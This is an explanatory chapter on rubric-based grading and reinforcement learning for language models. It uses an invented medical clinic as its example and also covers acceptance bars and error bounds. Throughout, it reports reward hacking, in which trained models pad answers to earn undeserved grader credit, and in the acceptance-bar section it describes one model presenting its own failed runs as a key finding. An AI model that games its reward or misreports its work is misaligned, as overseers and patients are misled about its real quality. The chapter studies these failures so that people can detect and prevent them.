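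Tests for computer code can reject correct solutions or accept wrong ones. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 tasks that the model o3 often failed and found serious faults in 59.4%. One task's tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the instructions never mentioned, so a working solution that used a different name would fail. Three experts had checked every task when OpenAI assembled the benchmark in 2024, which suggests that even careful review beforehand misses many faults.

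OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 tasks for closer review. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 27.4% of all the tasks to be broken, and the engineers put the figure at 34.1%. OpenAI settled on about 30%. Some tests rejected correct work, while others checked so little that incomplete work could pass. The best models had passed 80.3% of the tasks, so if 30% are broken, they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

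The clinic should therefore recheck its reference answers when a good system's answers differ from them. If the assistant gives a different dose from the answer key, a doctor who didn't write the key should compare both doses with the current guideline, without knowing which one came from the assistant. Otherwise, the doctor might defend the key out of loyalty to a colleague or reject it because the assistant's answer sounds confident. The doctor should also recheck a random sample of the answers that passed, since the assistant and the key may contain the same outdated dose.

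## Using the score to train a model

The invented clinic has so far used its score only to judge drafts, but its developers could also use it as the reward in reinforcement learning. The rubric and the graders would then need to be more reliable, because the assistant will learn to do whatever earns points, including things that earn them by mistake.

### From a rubric score to a reward

Reinforcement learning has improved language models most where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues extended it to open-ended questions. A language model grades each answer on the criteria in a rubric, and the weighted sum of those grades becomes the reward.

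The studies below all use a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same message, often 8 or 16.
2. A grader checks each answer against the criteria, and a program turns the grades into a reward.
3. The program compares each reward with the rest of the group: Advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.
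4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the assistant writes four drafts that receive rewards of 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.14, so the advantages are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training makes the assistant more likely to write the first draft and less likely to write the last. If all four had received the same reward, the assistant would have learned nothing from them.

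### Why a good score can make a bad reward

A grader that is wrong about one criterion in ten may still rank two finished systems correctly, because neither system has adapted to the grader's mistakes. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* that when the answers are fixed, an imperfect grader only adds noise. During training, however, any systematic mistake gives the system an incentive to produce answers that exploit it.

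In an example from *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026), a patient who has had a stent procedure asks how often to have check-ups and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only says that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader gives it the points.

To find out how often this happens, they took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had another model delete everything that satisfied it. GPT-4o-mini still gave the credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When the other model deleted only generic statements instead, the rates were 93.1% and 95.0%. Deleting the required content therefore lowered the rate by only 11 percentage points more than deleting generic statements for GPT-4o-mini, and by 25 points more for GPT-5.4-mini.

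A single undeserved credit can make training reinforce a draft it should discourage. Suppose four drafts receive rewards of 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The draft with 0.6 is above the mean of 0.55, so training reinforces it. But if 0.2 of its reward was for an instruction the draft didn't include, its correct reward is 0.4, and training should have discouraged it because 0.4 is below the corrected mean of 0.5.

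When the reward rises but the quality it stands for doesn't, researchers call it reward hacking.

### A weak grader and a strong one

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of grader matters. They trained the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on either medical or science questions, with either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), for four training runs in all. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but its grades played no part in training.

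Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the training grader had just started to give credit, and calculated:

Exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected / weight of all newly credited criteria

| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
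| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, about two-thirds of the model's apparent gains came from undeserved credit. These rates are probably underestimates, because credit counted as undeserved only if all three panel models rejected it. The rate of undeserved credit in medicine rose similarly for larger versions of the model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

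In training, the weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, gave roughly seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Such a large difference would have been hard to predict from an ordinary check of the graders. In a comparison with medical experts' grades, which used different rubrics and answers, GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2, about the same as the panel models, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement.

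Training with the weak grader raised the model's HealthBench score from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, but the score then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The weak grader kept giving the model higher scores during that decline, so a team that relied on it would have had no reason to stop at step 200. With the strong grader, the model's HealthBench score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 wrong credits into three kinds. The examples here come from the invented clinic:

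- **Part of the requirement (36.0%).** The criterion is "Tells the patient to call an ambulance and not to drive", and the draft only mentions the ambulance.
- **Implied but not stated (34.6%).** The draft calls the man's chest tightness "potentially serious", and the grader treats this as telling him to call an ambulance.
- **Right topic, wrong claim (29.4%).** The draft tells him to "seek medical advice", and the grader accepts this as close enough.

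The proportions were nearly the same for both graders, so the strong grader seems to make the same mistakes less often. The clinic can prevent many mistakes of the first kind by splitting the criterion in two.

### What a better grader cannot fix

Even a perfect grader can only apply the rubric it has. After the medical run with the strong grader, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three graders compare the trained model's answers with the untrained model's. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't.

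They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric. Training had raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. These drops partly reflect the rating instructions, which asked about padding and told the graders to pay special attention to false claims, but false medical claims are a defect under any instructions. Overall quality fell less than half as much with the strong grader as with the weak one.

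The researchers attribute this to the rubrics mostly rewarding added content. Criteria for something that should be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria against errors and unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. These results are consistent with the explanation but don't prove it, because nobody retrained the model with a more balanced rubric. The researchers also ran each configuration only once.

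### How a weighted sum rewards the wrong things

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to how the reward combines the criteria. The study trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with a weighted sum of the criteria as the reward, then measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria, which resemble those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on held-out criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an answer clearly states an emergency referral.

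Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Appropriateness also fell by more than half in a larger version of the model, with 8 billion parameters. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained 4B model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One criterion was that an emergency referral should not be so wordy that it might distract the user from seeking care.

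The study explains this by comparing what each criterion pays with how hard it is to meet. If pᵢ is the probability that an answer meets criterion i, and wᵢ is its weight, then:

Expected reward = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Raising pᵢ always increases the score at the same rate, whether or not the answer meets any other criterion. A reminder to drink plenty of water can add as many points as a correct decision about urgency, and the model can already write the reminder.

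When a group of criteria earns points only if an answer meets all of them, the expected reward for meeting one is proportional to the chance that the answer meets the rest. In the clinic's rubric for the man with the tight chest, calling an ambulance is worth 10 of the 22 points and not driving is worth 3. Suppose only 5% of drafts mention the ambulance, whether or not they also say "do not drive". Under a weighted sum, always adding "do not drive" raises the expected reward by 3/22, or 0.14. If the two criteria form an all-or-nothing group worth 13 points, it adds only 13/22 × 0.05, or 0.03, so the assistant gains little from the warning until it also mentions the ambulance.

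This is an argument about incentives, and it doesn't prove what training will do. But the study tested it before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measuring how the reward changed, on a scale of 100:

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria in groups | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
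| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

The full method, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and rewrites each group as a paragraph that ends with a reason to fail, such as delaying urgent care. It still adds up the group scores.

The weighted sum gives a large reward for dropping a name and almost no penalty for a dangerous recommendation. The last row is worrying for all three rewards, since even the full method deducts only 2.2 points for deleting the key advice. This is possibly because many of the answers were already failing the group that contained the advice, so deleting it could lower their scores only a little.

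### Was the weighted sum to blame?

The study then retrained the model with different rewards. Except for the untrained model, each row is an average of three runs.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled and some others reweighted | 25.3 | 32.0 |
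| Weighted sum, plus a criterion for answering what the user asked | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall grade for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Full method | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Full method, plus the same extra criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Shorter answers and new weights made little difference. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points. The full method did slightly better, but its answers were still far less appropriate than the untrained model's. The results suggest that the harm comes from rewarding each criterion separately. They don't show that all-or-nothing groups are the best alternative, because a single overall grade worked just as well and needs no groups.

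The extra criterion supports Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation too. Adding it to the weighted sum recovered 8.2 points, almost as much as grouping did. The two explanations are compatible, and the best result in the table came from changing both the rubric and the way it combines criteria. (The extra criterion asks for nearly the same thing as the held-out ones, so the study doesn't count it as part of its method.)

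Adding a penalty for drifting away from the untrained model to the full method also helped. With a moderate penalty, the full method scored 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage, keeping most of the original appropriateness and nearly half of its gain in coverage. The weighted sum with the same penalty scored only 27.9 for appropriateness and 27.7 for coverage.

These are small models, and language models did all the grading. The main grader, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agreed with physicians' grades almost as well as the average physician did. But a grader from the same family as the training grader measured a fall of 8 points instead of 28, so using a closely related grader can hide much of the damage. On a separate measure of appropriateness, training with a weighted sum lowered scores in science and dialogue but raised them in writing.

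### Gates, and what they cost

Yu and colleagues gate the score on the essential criteria in tasks that involve images. When a criterion has a definite correct value, a language model extracts the value from the response and a program checks it. The extracting model isn't given the correct value, so it can't copy it.

Their method scored an average of 0.8 to 1.7 points higher across 15 benchmarks than training on checkable final answers alone. They didn't test the gate separately, so its contribution is unclear. The evidence for the program is better. On answers that never stated a conclusion, the grader gave undeserved credit for 11.5% of criteria with the program and 15.1% without it. The clinic can use the same arrangement for doses.

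A strict gate can also stop the assistant from learning. If every draft in a group scores zero, all the advantages are zero too. Suppose 5% of the assistant's early drafts mention an ambulance when they should. The chance that all eight drafts in a group fail is 0.95⁸, or 66%, so the assistant would learn nothing from about two-thirds of the emergency messages. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a similar problem when all the criteria were put into a single all-or-nothing group. In about two-thirds of the groups of answers, every answer earned the same reward, and coverage was 1.5 points lower than when the criteria were split into several groups.

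Capping the reward instead of setting it to zero doesn't solve this in GRPO. Suppose eight drafts all omit the ambulance, and the cap leaves one with a reward of 5/22 and the others with 3/22. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which removes their scale. The best of these dangerous drafts therefore gets an advantage of about 2.6, the same as if it had earned full marks and the others zero, so training would strongly reinforce a draft that could leave the man at home.

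Before relying on the gate, it is safer to train the assistant until some of its drafts pass, which the developers could do by having it imitate good emergency replies by nurses. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* offers some support for imitation. It also trained a model to copy answers that had each scored best out of six. The model's appropriateness rose from 54.1 to 66.3 with this training, and its coverage was about the same as the full method's. The quality of the copied answers may explain part of this, and the model did 5.7 points worse on medical exam questions. But the result suggests that a rubric score can be good enough to pick examples even when it makes a poor target for reinforcement learning.

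### Dropping or revising criteria during training

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step. A trick such as opening every answer with a tidy list to satisfy "well-organized" then no longer reliably earns reward. All answers in a group are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards are still comparable.

The researchers trained with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, they also graded answers to separate test questions with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger grader that costs 20 times as much. Without dropout, an 8-billion-parameter model's medical score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. In science, the score from Sonnet fell 21.5 points from its peak.

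Dropping half the criteria reduced that fall to 16.4 points. Over steps 400 to 600, the average score in science was 57.4% with dropout and 50.4% without it. In medicine, it was 30.1% with dropout and 28.2% without it, but dropping 60% of the criteria was worse than dropping none. Removing near-duplicate criteria together helped a little more. If two duplicates are each dropped independently half the time, both are absent only 25% of the time. Otherwise, at least one remains and keeps rewarding the same trick.

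The medical gains are uncertain. Most settings had only one run, and when Yang and colleagues repeated the 50% setting with a 4-billion-parameter model, the average score was 23.1% instead of 26.2%, compared with 23.2% for the model without dropout. The larger gain in science is more convincing, but the peak scores were similar with and without dropout, so a team that stops training at the peak gets most of the benefit without using dropout. Random dropping would also remove the clinic's ambulance criterion from half the training steps. The researchers suggest exempting essential criteria, but haven't tested this.

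Fan and Yoon change the rubric in response to the model's errors. Between stages of training, a language model can rewrite a vague criterion, for example from "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". The new wording has to agree better with a reference panel's grades on held-out answers and keep the original meaning. Criteria that the model often fails gain weight, but a minor one can never overtake a more serious one of the same kind. The grader also gives three scores for each criterion, and only the lowest counts:

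Credit = min(requirement satisfied, required content present, claim supported)

An answer that never asks for the patient's location should therefore get no credit for doing so, however sensible it sounds.

This method raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on HealthBench's hard questions from 10.56 under ordinary GRPO to 13.02. Freezing the rubric and weights lowered accuracy by 3.17 points, and removing the evidence checks lowered it by 1.22. But Dr. GRPO, a variant that changes the training formula instead of the rubric, scored 13.28. Each result comes from a single run, so these differences may be partly due to chance. Retraining from the start with the final rubric reached only 9.04, barely above the untrained model's 8.83. A rubric revised to correct errors that appear late in training may therefore work poorly at the start.

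Changing the criteria's weights has had mixed results. It seemed to help in Fan and Yoon's method and made little difference to the weighted sum in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. It did harm when Yang and colleagues gave more weight to the criteria on which the answers in a group differed most. None of these remedies is reliable enough for the clinic to train its assistant without watching for reward hacking.

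### Checks before and during training

The invented clinic's developers use the following procedure.

1. **Edit some drafts and see what the reward pays for.** They take 100 drafts and make several versions of each. One version rephrases the draft, one deletes the most important instruction, one adds a needless test and one adds a list of loosely related facts. Rephrasing shows how much the reward varies by chance. If deleting the ambulance instruction costs no more than that, they fix the rubric or the grader before training.

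2. **Keep some criteria and messages out of training.** The doctors write held-out criteria about the draft as a whole, such as "The patient can tell from the first sentence what to do". Using different messages alone would not reveal what the training rubric leaves out.

3. **Use a separate grader for the held-out criteria.** It should come from a different model family, and the doctors check it against their own grades first. It can cost more per draft because it grades only a few hundred drafts at a time.

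4. **Check early and often.** In a repeat of the weighted-sum runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps. The developers therefore test the untrained assistant and then check every 20 steps.

5. **Read the drafts.** At each check, a doctor reads 20 drafts, including some with very high rewards. Length is a useful warning sign, since answers grew to several times their original length in both medical studies that measured it.

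6. **Stop when the two scores part.** If the reward keeps rising while the held-out score falls at two checks in a row, the developers stop and go back to the version with the best held-out score.

Here is how a run might look, with invented figures:

| Training step | Reward | Held-out score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 71% | 70 words |
| 20 | 0.60 | 75% | 82 words |
| 40 | 0.67 | 77% | 95 words |
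| 60 | 0.73 | 74% | 121 words |
| 80 | 0.78 | 69% | 158 words |

The developers keep the version from step 40. The three-point drop at step 60 could be chance, so they wait for a second drop. Because they chose the version by its held-out score, 77% is probably a little too high, and they still need fresh messages for the final test.

A team that can't use a second grader can instead track what Mahmoud and colleagues call the self-internalization gap. The model writes answers with the rubric in view, and a program measures how much less probability the model assigns to those same answers when it can't see the rubric. As long as the gap is shrinking, the model is learning to write such answers without the rubric. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The gap can therefore warn of a bad grader, but it can't detect what a rubric leaves out. With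 the strong grader, it kept shrinking almost to the end of training, although the panel preferred the untrained model's medical answers when it graded without the rubric.

If the held-out score is below the untrained assistant's at every check, the clinic should keep the untrained assistant and repair the rubric before training again.

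## Setting the bar for acceptance and testing against it

Once the developers have chosen a version of the assistant, the invented clinic has to decide whether to use it. The clinic needs an acceptance bar it can justify, and a way to tell whether the assistant really meets the bar or was lucky with the test messages.

### Grounds for a bar

| Ground | Possible bar for the invented clinic | Main weakness |
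|---|---|---|
| Present practice | At least as many acceptable replies as patients get now | Present practice may be poor, or nobody may have measured it |
| An average person | As good as a typical nurse | Typical nurses make mistakes that a machine could avoid |
| The best person | As good as the clinic's most careful nurse | It could exclude an assistant that would improve most replies |
| Tolerable harm | At most one critical error in 1,000 drafts | Somebody has to say how much harm is tolerable |

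Current practice is usually the fairest starting point, because the clinic is choosing between the assistant and what its patients get today. The comparison has to cover everything that would change. If the nurses write slightly better replies but take two days to send them, a reply from the assistant within the hour could still do patients more good.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that people vary, so a team that wants human-level performance has to say whether it means the average person or the best one, and whether the system must do better on every measure. They add that one might demand more of a machine than of a person, partly because its decisions can be harder to contest. The clinic has another reason to demand more, because six nurses make different mistakes, while one assistant can repeat the same mistake with every patient who has the same problem.

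If nobody currently does the task, the team has to decide directly how much harm it will accept. The law rarely specifies the amount. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy.

The bar also depends on the system's role. If the assistant replaces the nurse, its own replies have to meet the bar. If it drafts replies for her, the replies she sends have to meet it, so the clinic has to test the nurse and the assistant together. They may do worse than the nurse would alone if she gets used to good drafts and stops reading them closely.

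Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that a system for triage, which decides who gets attention first, may be acceptable even if it performs worse than the existing procedure. This seems right only if the people it ranks low still get attention in time. An assistant that puts a message about a mild rash at the bottom of the nurse's list does no harm if she finishes the list by noon. If she never reaches the bottom, the assistant has in effect replaced her for those patients and should meet the stricter bar.

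### A high average with no acceptable work

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI. Graders compared the results by hand with the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but no model met that standard on any task. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre, so the same work could pass or fail depending on which human standard is used.

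If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each of them 82% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all ten in only 14% of attempts, so a score of 82% may be further from acceptable than it looks.

The missing requirements may also be the hard ones. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the previous round of tests, the leading models met 65% of the requirements, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it. GPT-6 Astra, for example, ran a pilot experiment with such a low limit on output length that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was studying.

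Models can do some of Epoch's work despite these results. Epoch had removed a chart-making task from the earlier round because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. A test that drops tasks once models can do them will tend to show low pass rates.

The clinic should therefore state its bar as a share of acceptable drafts, not as an average score. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* uses this kind of measure for freelance projects, counting a project only if human evaluators judge the AI's work to be at least as good as a paid professional's. The best result has risen from 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out to 15.8%, achieved by Fable 5.

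### Non-inferiority margins

Suppose the clinic wants the assistant's drafts to be about as good as the replies its nurses write now. No test can prove that two rates are exactly equal, and finding no statistically significant difference isn't enough to show that they are close, because a small test often misses a large difference.

Medical researchers handle this with a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss they would accept in return for a new treatment's other advantages. The treatment passes if the loss is within the margin even on a pessimistic reading of the results.

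For the clinic, doctors grade a nurse's reply and the assistant's draft for each of n messages, without knowing which is which. Let a be the number of messages for which only the assistant's draft is acceptable, and b the number for which only the nurse's reply is. The one-sided 95% lower limit for the difference is approximately:

Lower limit = (a − b)/n − 1.645 × √(a + b − (a − b)²/n) / n

Suppose a is 30 and b is 35 in a test of 500 messages. The assistant's rate is 1 percentage point lower, and the lower limit is −3.7 points. The assistant passes if the margin is 5 points and fails if it is 3. If the clinic had tested only 50 messages, with a = 3 and b = 4, the difference would have been far from significant, but the lower limit would have been about −11 points.

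The doctors have to set the margin before they see any results, because it is a judgement about what the nurses' saved time is worth. They also need a good grader, because a poor one makes systems look more alike. The clinic measured a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97% for its model grader, so a true gap of 6 points would appear as about 4.6 points (6 × 0.77). A large enough test would then pass an assistant whose true gap is outside the 5-point margin.

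Comparing each new version only with the last can also lower the standard. If each version is allowed to be 5 points worse than the one before, quality could fall by 20 points over four updates without any version failing. The clinic therefore compares every version with the nurses' replies.

The margin applies only to the overall rate of acceptable replies, so the clinic keeps its separate limit on critical errors.

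### Testing a limit on rare errors

The clinic decides to tolerate at most one critical error in 1,000 drafts. In its comparison of systems A and B on 1,000 messages, A made two critical errors and B made none. B's observed rate is below the limit, but that could easily be luck. A system that makes a critical error in one draft out of 500, twice the limit, has a 14% chance of making none in 1,000.

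Lonkar recommends comparing the limit with an upper confidence bound instead of the observed rate. When a test finds no errors, the one-sided 95% bound is the error rate U at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time. The chance of n clean cases is (1 − U)ⁿ, and setting this equal to 0.05 gives:

U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 1,000 cases, U is about 0.3%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same answer. The equivalent bound for A, which made two errors, is about 0.63%. These results don't show that either system meets a limit of 0.1%.

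Rearranging the formula gives the number of clean cases that the clinic needs:

n ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − limit)

For a limit of 0.1%, that is 2,995. If the test turns up any critical errors, it has to be larger.

| Critical errors found | Upper bound after 1,000 cases | Cases needed to show a rate of 0.1% or less |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% | 2,995 |
| 1 | 0.47% | About 4,740 |
| 2 | 0.63% | About 6,290 |

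The smallest possible test often rejects good systems. A system with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing by producing 2,995 clean drafts. If the clinic tests 6,290 cases and allows two errors, the system's chance of passing rises to 39%.

### What the calculation assumes

The formula treats the cases as independent. Lonkar warns that pages from one bank statement, or invoices from one supplier's template, are not independent trials. For the same reason, the clinic's three drafts of the same message don't count as three cases, and four messages from one patient about one rash count as fewer than four.

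The test cases must also resemble those the assistant will handle. A test on July's messages could miss errors that matter in January, when more patients write about chest infections. The bound covers only the errors that the grader notices. If the grader catches 80% of critical errors and finds none in 1,000 drafts, the bound is about 0.37%.

The clinic also has to say whether its limit is a percentage of all messages or of emergencies. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 messages are emergencies and the assistant misses none of them. The upper bound on missed emergencies is then 0.3% of all messages, but 5.8% of emergencies. To show that the assistant misses at most 0.1% of emergencies, the clinic would need to test it on 2,995 emergencies with none missed. At the same rate of emergencies, that means collecting about 60,000 messages.

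### When the clinic can't afford the test

Grading only the messages where a critical error is possible can save work. The doctors have already noted for each test message what harm an error could do. If critical errors are possible in only 10% of messages, a limit of 0.1% of all messages is the same as 1% of the risky ones, and 299 clean drafts are enough. Somebody still has to sort about 3,000 messages to find them, but sorting is quicker than grading. The saving depends on the doctors being right that errors in the other 90% can't be critical.

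The clinic can also take the nurse's checks into account. If she catches at least 80% of critical errors, the drafts can have a critical error rate of up to 0.5% and the replies that patients receive will still meet a 0.1% limit. B's bound of 0.3% is low enough, but A's bound of 0.63% is too high.

The clinic also needs evidence for the 80% catch rate. It could plant drafts containing known critical errors in the nurse's queue, with a safeguard that stops them from reaching patients. If she catches 14 out of 14, the lower bound on her catch rate is about 81%. Her everyday rate may be lower, because planted errors can be easier to spot and people read more carefully when they expect a test.

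If none of this is practical, the clinic can narrow the assistant's job to messages about forms and opening hours, where a critical error is much less likely. It can also choose a higher limit, but it has to do so before the test and give its reasons.

### Several looks and several gates

A team that finds an error and keeps testing until the result improves is more likely to pass a system it should reject. Suppose the clinic tests 2,995 messages, continues to 4,740 if it finds one critical error, and continues to 6,290 if it then has two. Each test alone would pass a system whose true critical-error rate is exactly 0.1% about 5% of the time, but the sequence would pass it about 9% of the time. The clinic can plan for three tests by dividing the 5% equally among them, but to pass at the first test it would then need 4,093 messages with no critical errors.

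Testing one version after another has a similar effect. If five versions all have true error rates exactly at the limit, and each is tested on a fresh set of messages, there is a 23% chance that at least one will pass. Reusing the same messages is worse, because the developers can fix the particular errors the test revealed.

Before the final test, Lonkar would also freeze any confidence cut-off used to decide what a person reviews. If no cut-off meets every limit, the system doesn't qualify to work without human review.

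Suppose the clinic sets separate limits for five kinds of critical error, such as missed emergencies and wrong doses. Lonkar notes that separate 95% bounds don't give 95% confidence in all of them together. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% chance of error among the bounds. Each of the five bounds then needs 99% confidence, which raises the number of clean cases needed from 2,995 to 4,603.

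The clinic needs this correction to claim that all five bounds hold at once, but not to avoid accepting a bad system. A system that breaks one of the limits has at most a 5% chance of passing that gate, so it has at most a 5% chance of passing all five. Each extra gate does, however, increase the chance that a good system fails through bad luck.

The claim about the drafts and the nurse together does need the correction, because it combines two bounds. With each bound at 97.5% confidence, B's bound rises to 0.37%, and the nurse has to catch all 17 planted errors. The combined rate then stays below 0.1%.

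### A good demonstration is a low bar

Some teams accept a system after watching it do the job once. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) measured how much this misses. The study tested four models on six kinds of document work from financial services, such as extracting the terms of a fund and checking whether an account balances. Each model did the work in three ways: plainly; with a citation and a stated confidence for each answer; and with an additional pass in which it checked its own output. This gave 72 configurations.

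A configuration passed the demonstration bar if it got everything right on one case in one run. The production bar had four parts:

- accuracy of at least 99% over all cases and three repeated runs
- the same output each time for the same input
- citations that really occurred in the source at least 95% of the time
- stated confidence that separated right answers from wrong ones reasonably well.

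Of the 72 configurations, 57 passed the demonstration bar and 32 passed the production bar. Accuracy contributed to 22 of the 25 failures among configurations that passed only the demonstration bar, but it was the sole cause of just two. Three configurations failed solely because their output changed between runs.

One open-weights model was right 93% of the time across all the work but only 32% of the time when checking accounts. It did about as well as chance at saying whether an account balanced, and much worse at finding the amount of the discrepancy. Someone who asked it only the yes-or-no question in a demonstration could easily have thought it worked.

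### Checking only the doubtful answers

Ahuja also calculated how much people would have to check to leave at most 1% of all answers wrong, if they started with the answers with the lowest stated confidence. Ahuja set the confidence cut-off on half the cases and tested it on the other half, much as a firm would calibrate on a pilot before starting work.

| Way of working | Review burden | Configurations that stayed within the 1% limit | Average time |
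|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 seconds |
| With citations and stated confidence | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 seconds |
| With a self-check as well | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 seconds |

Halving the review burden is a large saving, but the 100% figure for plain tools is partly a matter of definition. Without stated confidence, the method cannot choose which answers to skip, so it sends them all to a reviewer. But every model extracted fund terms with perfect accuracy in all three ways of working, so a firm that had established this in a pilot could have cut back its checks on that task without confidence scores.

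Stated confidence was also a poor guide on some real documents. It scored 0.52 for summaries of real filings, on a scale where 0.5 is worthless and 1 is perfect. The clinic's replies are more like those summaries than like a twelve-field form, so the clinic can't assume that confidence would halve its nurses' checking. The limit also failed in three of the 20 configurations with citations and confidence, so any team that skips reviews has to keep checking a sample of the answers it doesn't review.

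The study is small, and its bars are one practitioner's view of what a regulated firm needs. Four of the six kinds of work used synthetic documents, which are cleaner than real ones, and Ahuja expects a wider gap between the bars in practice. Results from the two kinds that used real filings give this some support, since no configuration met every applicable part of the production bar on either.

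A single confidence cut-off is unlikely to suit every kind of answer. Let q be the probability that an answer is right, L the loss from an error, c the cost of a review and r the chance that the answer is still wrong afterwards. Accepting the answer has an expected loss of (1 − q) × L, and reviewing it costs c + r × L. Lonkar shows that review is therefore worthwhile when:

q < 1 − r − c/L

Suppose the clinic counts each review as half a minor error and r is 2%. If the worst likely error is minor, with a weight of 1, the nurse should check the draft only when q is below 48%. If it is critical, with a weight of 100, she should check whenever q is below 97.5%.

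### The possible decisions

The test doesn't have to end in a plain yes or no.

| Decision | When it fits | Invented clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The system meets every limit without help | The assistant sends its own replies |
| Accept with review | The limits hold when a person checks the output, and tests show that the person catches enough errors | The nurse reads every draft |
| Restrict | The system meets the bar for some cases, and the team can reliably pick those out | The assistant answers only messages about forms and opening hours |
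| Reject | No form of use meets the limits, or checking takes longer than doing the work | The nurses go on writing the replies |

Based on its figures, the clinic can accept B with review once the nurse has passed the test with planted errors, but it can't accept A on the same terms. A might be safe for a narrower set of messages. The clinic would have to test this on new messages, because it would have chosen the set after seeing A's errors.

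Some teams write the decision as a rule that a computer can apply. *EduPluginBench* (Kadir, 2026) does this for plug-ins that AI models write for educational software. Each plug-in goes through five stages of checks, including whether it runs, is secure and respects students' privacy. Failing a stage adds 12, 5, 4, 3 or 2 points, depending on the stage, and the total determines whether the plug-in is admitted, quarantined or rejected. Kadir chose the cut-offs on one set of specifications, subject to rejecting at most 10% of sound plug-ins and quarantining at most 20%, then tested them unchanged on other specifications.

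The rule quarantines a plug-in at 1 point and rejects it at 2. The smallest penalty for failing a stage is 2 points, so the rule can never quarantine anything. In the test, it rejected all 330 faulty plug-ins and admitted all 20 sound ones, the same decisions Kadir would have made by rejecting every plug-in that failed any stage.

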